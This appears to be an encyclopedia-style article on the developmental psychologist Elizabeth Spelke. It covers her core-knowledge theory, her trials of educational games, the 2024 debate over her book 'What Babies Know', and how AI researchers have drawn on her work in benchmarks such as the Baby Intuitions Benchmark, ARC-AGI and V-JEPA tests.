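The lasting intuitive gains are impressive, since the children had no access to the games after the four months. Soon after the trial, those who had played the maths games picked out the odd shape 36% of the time, against 29% for the social-games group and 25% for the usual curriculum. Guessing would have given 17%. But the early gain in symbolic mathematics was small, and there was only weak evidence that it differed from the social-games group's result. The researchers concluded decisively that better intuitions did not prepare children to learn new mathematics in school.

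Dillon and colleagues checked whether poor tests could explain this. Older children scored higher than younger ones, and children's scores were consistent over time, so the tests seem to have been sound. But the early tests covered everyday words for shapes, such as "egg", while the later ones covered school terms, such as "rectangle". The children may therefore have kept their gains but found them no help with what school taught next.

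This result fits poorly with Spelke's theory but doesn't refute it. Children may need a sense of number to learn mathematics even if a weak sense of number isn't what holds poor children back. Her earlier work also suggests a reason for the failure. She had argued that words and symbols connect the core systems, but these games consisted mainly of dots and shapes and left number words to the players' conversation. The same five researchers then tried games that tie dots and shapes to mathematical words and symbols. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, reported that such games improve children's mathematics more, and for longer, than playing with words and symbols alone. Her theory predicts this, but the evidence was still in an unpublished manuscript when she wrote.

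According to Shaastra's *Mind the math gap*, Duflo and her fellow economist Abhijit Banerjee also brought Spelke a puzzle about older children: those who were quick with money in Indian markets did badly at mathematics in school. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Spelke was one of its seven authors (MIT News, 2025). Nearly all the children did complex arithmetic effectively on the job. They could also solve made-up market problems, but they struggled with the abstract sums taught in school.

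Schoolchildren without market jobs had the opposite difficulty. They did better on simple abstract problems, but only 1% correctly answered an applied market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. Banerjee and colleagues found that they also used written methods too slow to be practical. The two groups differ in many ways besides work, so comparing them cannot show how working in a market affects a child. The working children's results alone are stronger evidence, because a child who can add up a customer's bill can do arithmetic, even if that child cannot add a column of figures.

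The social games from Delhi had improved children's social skills by 0.44 standard deviations in the 2017 trial, and two Brazilian psychologists, Nara Côrtes Andrade and Chrissie Ferreira de Carvalho, developed a Portuguese version in Spelke's laboratory. *Evidence of board games building bedrock social skills* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that they tested it on 5- and 6-year-olds, most from families near or below the poverty line, in six public preschools in Salvador. Children in the two schools that used the social games became much better at recognising and naming emotions, while those in the two schools with maths games and the two with no games did not improve. With only two schools in each group, a good teacher or an unusual class could account for a lot of the difference. Spelke said she had once thought that interest in the subject and motivation to master it mattered most for learning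 in school, but now considers a child's engagement with teachers and classmates just as important.

### *What Babies Know*

Spelke spent 20 years writing her main theoretical work, *What Babies Know* (2022). The book describes six core systems, up from four in her 2000 lecture. She split the earlier system for people and their actions into one for agents and one for social beings, and added a system for forms.

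| System | What it represents | What Spelke thinks it supports later |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Distances and directions in the ground and other fixed surfaces | Mental maps and memory for events |
| Objects | Solid, lasting bodies that move only on contact | Everyday understanding of the physical world |
| Number | Approximate sizes of sets | Arithmetic and a sense of how common things are |
| Forms | Shapes and functions of living things, especially plants | Knowledge of plants, and of tools |
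| Agents | Beings that cause changes, with goals and costs | Planning and understanding causes |
| Social beings | Beings that share experiences and form bonds | Understanding of relationships and ethics |

The evidence for these systems is uneven. Researchers have studied places, objects and number for decades in many species, and Spelke presented the other three as hypotheses modelled on them. The form system is the most speculative. She thinks it evolved for recognising plants, which can feed, poison or prick animals, and that children in industrial societies use it to learn about manufactured objects instead.

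As in 2000, Spelke held that the systems last into adulthood and that other animals share them. In the book she also described them as automatic, unconscious and present from the start wherever researchers have been able to test this. People's sense of place has much in common with that of fish, whose ancestors separated from ours about 500 million years ago. Spelke argued that this long history explains why the systems are so abstract, since a system that has to work for both fish and people can represent only what their surroundings have in common. Newborns, for example, look longer at a face that is looking at them, but a sheep's or bird's gaze attracts them as much as a person's.

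In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) places core knowledge between perception and belief. Like perception, it operates without effort or awareness, but like belief, it deals with things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object no one has touched or the direction of a distant place. Core knowledge can contradict what a person believes. The object system treats things as moving only on contact, yet adults explain to their children that the earth goes round the sun, which happens without contact.

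Spelke still thought that people need language to combine the systems freely. In the book she argued that infants begin to do this because they start learning their native language in the womb and can use what they learn to build new concepts out of core ones. One new concept is that of a person as both an agent, who acts on things, and a social being, who shares experiences. She thinks infants acquire this concept towards their first birthday and need it to understand actions such as helping or giving a present.

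The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow challenged this with research on homesign, the gestures that deaf children of hearing parents invent when nobody around them signs. If these children understand giving, learning an established language cannot be essential. Spelke accepted that this would count against her, but predicted that homesigners would pick up their culture's ideas more slowly, because an established language has short, common words for the ideas its speakers find most useful. In studies, some homesigning adults have shown a limited grasp of exact numbers, which fits her prediction, but such adults have often missed schooling too.

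Spelke planned a second volume, *How Children Learn*, about the years from age 1 to the start of school. In 2024 she called it her next book, and it does not appear to have come out by late 2026. In November 2026 the Beijing newspaper 新京报 published *《婴儿知道什么》* (2026), which contains part of the prologue from a new Chinese translation of *What Babies Know*. The excerpt still described the sequel as a future book.

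### The 2024 exchange

In 2024, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a summary of the book with 25 commentaries and Spelke's response. Nine critics proposed further kinds of inborn core knowledge, such as knowledge of liquids and sand or of social groups, while three found her claims too strong.

Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler, two of those three, had trained with Eleanor Gibson, as Spelke had. They argued that conclusions about infants must rest on what infants visibly do, and that Spelke had drawn rich interpretations from the thin evidence of looking times. Spelke replied that looking is a baby's main way of exploring, as Gibson had taught, and that infants' knowledge is abstract but not rich, since their object system doesn't distinguish a toy duck from a shoe. Larger movements also need interpreting. A baby who tumbles down a slope may have misjudged it, lacked the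 strength to manage it, or just been trying it out.

She also claimed that reaching experiments confirm all the book's findings about objects. This is too strong if it means that action and looking always agree. Two-year-olds searching for a ball show no sign of the knowledge about solid shelves that 4-month-olds seem to show by looking. Brain recordings, which don't depend on how long a baby chooses to look, offer better support, at least for number. In a study published in 2023, Gennari, Dehaene and colleagues played sequences of 4 or 12 tones to sleepy or sleeping 3-month-olds while recording from 256 sensors on the scalp. A computer program learned to tell from the recordings which number a baby had heard, even when it could not rely on the length of the tones or the sequence. It could then also tell whether the babies, when awake, were seeing 4 or 12 objects.

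David Moore and David Lewkowicz, who had criticised Spelke's early work on sight and sound, objected to calling any of this knowledge innate. They argued that every ability develops through an interaction of genes and experience that begins at conception, so finding an ability at birth does not explain where it came from. They worried that the word "core" would discourage people from asking. They also pointed out that much of the evidence comes from infants who have had months of experience since birth.

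Spelke rejected their view that researchers should treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until experiments exclude it. She wrote that no experiment could meet that standard, because an animal needs a heartbeat to live and researchers therefore cannot remove the stimulation it provides. She also thought they defined learning too broadly. A concussion from a fall can change how a child thinks, but that change is not learning.

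Spelke corrected her definition of "innate" after the philosopher Armin Schulz pointed out a flaw in it. She now calls a system innate if it is "present and functional on the infant's first effective informational" encounters with the things it represents. Her book had said "perceptual" instead of "informational". The change accounts for the fact that people can learn about things they have never perceived, for instance by reading or hearing about them. Under the new definition, knowledge can also be innate even if a baby has encountered something before, provided the earlier encounters gave the baby no usable information.

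Under this definition, an innate system may still owe a lot to brain activity before birth, so part of the dispute with Moore and Lewkowicz is about what "innate" means. Experiments with 4-month-olds cannot show that a system is innate in this sense. The evidence has to come from newborns and from animals, such as chicks, whose experience researchers have controlled since hatching. The word "effective" also makes the claim harder to refute, because a defender can say that newborns who fail a test could not see the display well enough for it to count. That defence is fair only if newborns succeed when the display suits their eyesight, as they did with the rod.

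Susan Carey agreed that core knowledge exists but classed it as perception rather than thought. In her view, core systems represent things as pictures do, while concepts are structured more like sentences. Spelke answered that the distinction is less clear than that. When a rat finds its usual path blocked, it pauses, and cells in its brain that represent particular places fire in sequence along one possible route and then another. Each sequence consists of separate elements, like a sentence, but together they simulate a journey. Spelke thinks perception also mixes the two formats.

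This is a reasonable answer to Carey's argument about format, but it leaves open whether core knowledge is anything more than perception. Brian Scholl, who studies how adults see causes and living things, suggested that it isn't. Spelke granted that her book "may be misnamed" if he is right, but gave two reasons for resisting his view. First, people find their way to places they cannot see and keep track of social bonds, which are also invisible, and both tasks involve the hippocampus, a part of the brain better known for memory than for vision. Second, she suspects that core knowledge lies in older structures beneath the cortex, though as far as she knew, nobody had recorded activity there while infants or chicks did the relevant tasks.

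She also conceded that her book had given too little attention to navigation by landmarks, which softens her long-standing emphasis on the shape of the surroundings. She acknowledged that it had ignored what babies know about themselves, too. Berke and Jara-Ettinger, in *Core knowledge, visual illusions, and the discovery of the self*, proposed that core knowledge could help people discover how their own minds work. For example, water that seems to lie on a hot road retreats as a driver approaches, and someone who expects things to stay put can conclude that their eyes are at fault. Spelke was more inclined to think that children acquire explicit knowledge of themselves through learning, but promised to consider the topic in the sequel.

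### Students, awards and present post

Many of the experiments described here began as students' projects. Philip Kellman, who led the work on the moving rod, also built Spelke's first baby laboratory at Penn. According to her publication list and *Elizabeth Spelke*, from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), a research centre based at MIT, her Harvard advisees include Shari Liu, Ashley Thomas, Brandon Woo and Moira Dillon, first author of the Delhi trial. Thomas and Woo study how infants understand social relationships and judge people who help others. In 2021 the Association for Psychological Science and the developmental division of the American Psychological Association each gave Spelke a mentoring award.

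The US National Academy of Sciences elected Spelke a member in 1999 and awarded her its Prize in Psychological and Cognitive Sciences in 2014. She received the Jean Nicod Prize in Paris in 2009, and the accompanying lectures helped her work out the central ideas of *What Babies Know*. In 2016 she won the C.L. de Carvalho-Heineken Prize for Cognitive Sciences. According to Paris IEA's *Elizabeth Spelke*, her sabbaticals in Paris led to lasting collaborations with French researchers, and she has served on a scientific advisory board for the French education ministry.

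In October 2026 O'Grady still described Spelke as Harvard's Marshall L. Berkman Professor of Psychology. Her current projects cover objects, people, number, geometry and the living world, according to Harvard University's *Elizabeth S. Spelke*. In her newest work, she asks whether research on children's learning and research on artificial intelligence can help each other.

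## How AI researchers came to use Spelke's work, 2013–2026

Spelke's findings reached AI mainly through people who had worked with her. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation funded the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, where psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study human and machine intelligence together. Spelke became a member, as did Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT professor who builds computer models of human thought. He worked with her on the 2017 effort study. In a lecture that the center published, Spelke used infants' understanding of objects, agents and social interactions to ask where abstract ideas come from.

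### A video-game engine in the mind

In "Mind games" (2017), Tomer Ullman, Spelke, Peter Battaglia and Tenenbaum compared intuitive physics, people's everyday expectations about how objects move and collide, to the software that handles physics in a video game. A game has to look right in real time, so this software takes shortcuts. It stores a rough solid body for each object, moves the bodies forward in small steps and checks for collisions, while separate software draws the detailed surfaces. The comparison suits infants because their object system also tracks solid bodies while ignoring much of what they look like.

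Some AI researchers treat core knowledge as a specification for a program, which should represent solid, lasting objects from the start instead of having to discover them. In 2019 Kevin Smith, Spelke, Tenenbaum and others built such a model, which represents objects coarsely and produces a surprise signal when events differ from its predictions. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, prefer a rival approach but agree that such models are one possible way to put core knowledge into a computer.

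In her 2024 reply to commentators, Spelke extended the idea to core knowledge in general. She suggested that the core systems work as generative models, which simulate how a scene or event comes about. Such a model can be run forwards to predict where a rolling ball will go, or backwards to infer what set it rolling. Its rules resemble a programming language but its simulations resemble pictures, and Spelke used this to argue against Susan Carey's view that core knowledge is purely picture-like. Her proposal remains a hypothesis about infants, since a program can make the same predictions as a baby but arrive at them differently.

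"Building machines that learn and think like people", also from 2017, made the case to AI researchers directly. Brenden Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people need far fewer examples than neural networks partly because children have "start-up software" for understanding objects and other people. Luo, Li and Deng still used the phrase to explain core knowledge in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (2025).

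### DARPA and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced its Machine Common Sense programme in 2018. In part of the programme, DARPA sought computer models that could match infants' understanding of objects, agents and places, three of Spelke's core systems. It also used the infant experiments to test machines.

Using these tests does not commit anyone to Spelke's view of where infants' abilities come from. David Moore, who criticised her claims about innateness in 2024, discussed his work evaluating the programme on a podcast, Human Centered's *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*

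One product of the programme was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, from the New York University group of Moira Dillon, a former student of Spelke's. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned infant experiments on goals and preferences into animations of simple shapes seen from above. In one task, a shape moves eight times to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. An observer who thinks the shape wants that object should expect it to take a new path, while one who has only noticed where it goes should expect the old path. The researchers measured a model's surprise by comparing its largest prediction error in each version, and guessing would score 50%.

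They trained three neural networks on most of a set of 28,000 practice episodes, which showed the elements of the test tasks but not in the same combinations as the tests. The network that predicted the next video frame scored 47.6% on the swapped objects. It scored 99.9% on one test of whether a shape would take an efficient route, but only 50.1% when it also had to recognise that a shape that had previously moved inefficiently might not take one. In the preference task, the networks tended to predict that the shape would go to whichever object was nearer.

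The group had not yet tested babies on these animations. A 2023 study did so with 84 infants aged 11 months, according to *Human babies still show more common sense than AI … for now* (Akpan, 2023). The babies looked longer when the shape went to the other object. The three networks in that study either predicted that the shape would return to the same location or made no clear prediction.

By then, a different kind of program had done much better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), also DARPA-funded, reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks. Its model assumes from the start that agents have goals and differ in how efficiently they pursue them, so it only has to infer each agent's goals and habits. The result is good evidence that built-in structure helps with these tasks, though the model's designers knew which tasks it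 would be tested on. The failures of the 2021 networks are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

### ARC: puzzles that assume core knowledge

François Chollet, an AI engineer, borrowed core knowledge for a different purpose. In a paper of November 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. A fair comparison between people and machines needs puzzles that don't reward language or schooling, so his test, ARC, assumes only basic ideas of objects, goals, number and geometry. The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being changed by an unstated rule, then applies the rule to a new grid. In April 2020 the best AI systems got about 12% right, according to Knight (2020), in *It's Called Artificial Intelligence—but What Is Intelligence?*

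The current version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
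| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. The standard scores are better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter scores better show what the models can do.

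AI systems have nearly solved the older grid puzzles too. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2's private test scored 91.25% in December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027 that will test invention.

ARC presupposes core knowledge and tests what a solver can build on it, so its scores do not measure core knowledge itself. The low scores of 2020 did not show that machines lacked any particular core system. The high scores of 2026 show that a model can acquire whatever understanding of objects, number and goals these games require, but not that it has anything like an infant's systems.

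### Learning physics from video

Garrido and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested core knowledge more directly with V-JEPA, a model that has no hand-coded concept of an object. During training, the software hides parts of ordinary videos, and V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of each hidden part rather than every pixel. The model also learns the format of these summaries.

The researchers then used a version of the violation-of-expectation method. They gave V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted a pair as correct if the model's prediction error was larger for the impossible one. In February 2025 they reported scores of 98%, 66% and 62% on three benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. Two multimodal language models, which take images or video as well as text, and a model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks.

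Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine does not need hardwired core knowledge to acquire intuitive physics. The 98% score supports this for the simpler violations, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, but much about the other two scores remains unexplained.

On the benchmark with the 66% score, smaller versions of V-JEPA beat untrained networks on gravity, support and inertia, but not reliably on solidity or collisions. Infants grasp solidity first. Spelke took this as a sign that they don't learn physics just by noticing what usually happens, which is roughly how V-JEPA learns. The comparison is loose, because some test videos are harder than others, V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds at a time, and it showed no reliable success on gravity in another benchmark. Even so, the difference is a reason to doubt that infants and V-JEPA acquire their expectations in the same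 way.

A harder benchmark, IntPhys2, has moving cameras and more realistic lighting. In December 2025, Su, LeGris and colleagues used it in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* to test whether a model learns more physics from a baby's view of the world than from internet video. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three young children had worn on their heads. It scored 50%, exactly chance. A later, larger V-JEPA trained on about 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, and the best of the four models they tested scored 54%, compared with 96% for people.

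More video alone evidently did not help much. But these results don't show that babies need inborn knowledge of physics, because the recordings cover a small part of what a child sees and none of what a child feels when pushing or dropping something. Su and colleagues think data on a learner's own actions may be what is missing.

### Tests of multimodal models

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, describes the broadest test to use Spelke's term "core knowledge". The test has 1,503 questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities. In one video, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model must identify which cup hides the ball. The team tested 230 models, each with 11 styles of prompt.

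The models did worse on abilities that the researchers classed as basic, such as knowing that hidden objects persist, than on those they classed as advanced. Increasing model size improved the basic abilities less than the advanced ones, or not at all. The researchers also altered the crucial detail in some images so that the right answer changed, and found that larger models still relied on shortcuts.

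Models clearly did badly on some tasks that people find trivial. It is less clear that those tasks test core knowledge in Spelke's sense, because Li and colleagues sorted the abilities by Jean Piaget's stages of development. They put understanding what others want in the most advanced group, while Spelke thinks infants have a core system for agents and their goals. Their list also includes tool use and mechanical reasoning, which she thinks develop later, and has no separate category for number. The paper's main contrast between core and advanced abilities therefore depends on a classification that Spelke would not accept.

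Newer tests have found similar gaps:

- January 2026: Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, set 388 visual puzzles, such as following one line through a tangle. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults. In a pilot study it was also about 20 points behind 6-year-olds.
- June 2026: Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Models did well on vocabulary and arithmetic, but every model was near chance at telling a rotated shape from its mirror image.
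- October 2026: Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WOVEN*, asked how actions change a scene. GPT-5.4 scored 65.8%, the highest of 38 models, while people scored 92.3%.

All three tests used models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gaps may have narrowed. The tests also require abilities that develop well after infancy. A 4-month-old can't solve a maze, but nobody would take that as evidence against core knowledge.

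Fan and colleagues also trained a small model on more than 20,000 of their own questions. Its score rose from 26.4% to 89.3%, and it did almost as well on two kinds of scene it hadn't been trained on. But when the researchers changed the layout or appearance of the starting scene and kept the action and question the same, it scored only 38.3%, where guessing would score 25%. This suggests that training can quickly close a gap on a benchmark without making a model understand the situation reliably.

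### Built in or learned?

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that AI should "grow up" instead of only "scaling up". He thinks brains are made from the start to build models of the world and choose actions. This, he argues, is how mice learn so much from so little, with no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. He thinks systems that begin by learning patterns in data are bound to have uneven abilities. His example is GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students but less than 75% on one for 8- to 10-year-olds. He would start with a program that reasons about possible worlds and use a language model to translate words into the program's terms. He still calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing" for those who can afford it.

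The best-known statement of the opposing view is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which Luo and colleagues quote. Sutton argued that researchers should stop building simple ideas of space, objects and agents into machines and build in only general methods for discovering such things. Luo and colleagues take a position in between. They think language models lack core knowledge but could acquire it through training on many artificial examples made to teach it.

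Sutton's view has so far been the better prediction of how to build capable machines. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning. This is close to the kind of explicit world model that Tenenbaum wants to build in, but a trained model produced it. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Tenenbaum's case is stronger on efficiency and reliability, because a child learns from far less language than any leading model, and small changes to a scene can still make trained models fail.

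Neither outcome would settle how infants come to know things. If a machine acquires object permanence by general learning, then the ability can be learned from experience, given enough of the right data. Infants might still acquire it another way. Machines can also learn under conditions very different from a baby's. One version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video, roughly two weeks of a baby's waking life, but repeated the clips about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of footage. If a machine fails, a different learning method might still succeed.

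### What Spelke has said about AI

Spelke's own comments on AI are more modest than the claims others have built on her work. In *BI 048 Liz Spelke* (2019), a September interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, she discussed what AI might gain from research on infants. Wired featured her in May 2020, in the article that also described Chollet's test. Knight wrote that even experts like Spelke don't know precisely how babies learn, and took her work to suggest that people are born able to learn some things quickly, such as what happens when you drop something. The example is odd, because the babies in her experiments took a long time to show any sensitivity to gravity. Tenenbaum supplied the article's argument that AI programs will need a basic understanding of physics and psychology.

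In her 2024 reply, Spelke looked forward to using data from large groups of infants to compare computer models of how infants think and learn, and cited the Baby Intuitions Benchmark as an example. She was interested there in using computers to learn about babies, and did not discuss language models, AI risk or AI governance.

### What language leaves unsaid

One of Spelke's claims about people also clearly bears on language models. In *What Babies Know*, she argued that language never expresses core knowledge, because everyone has it and so nobody needs to mention it, and because it is unconscious and so people cannot put it into words.

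Yi Lin and Moira Dillon produced evidence against the second reason. They showed adults two points and two line segments that formed an open figure, and asked them to click where the next point should go. People who heard that the figure was a path with stops continued the zigzag, keeping its distances and directions, while those who heard that it showed the edges and corners of an object completed a parallelogram. A few ordinary words were enough to make people use either the geometry that Spelke attributes to the place system or the one she attributes to the form system. When the description mentioned only points and lines on an abstract surface, people responded much as they did to the path.

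Spelke accepted that ordinary language seems to activate core knowledge, but added that it might do so indirectly, through everyday concepts that people have built on top of the core systems. Either way, the experiment studied adults who already had those systems, so it cannot show that words could supply the systems to a learner who lacked them.

The fact that people seldom state core knowledge in writing is weak evidence that a language model cannot learn it from text. People seldom write that a ball cannot pass through a shelf, but they often write about shelves that hold things up and doors that keep people out. A model that predicts such text well has to capture many of the consequences of solidity, even if no sentence states the principle. Spelke did not conclude in her reply that language models cannot learn core knowledge from text. Luo and colleagues came closer to that conclusion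 when they argued that core knowledge appears too early in childhood to come from language, whereas language models get their reasoning abilities from linguistic data.
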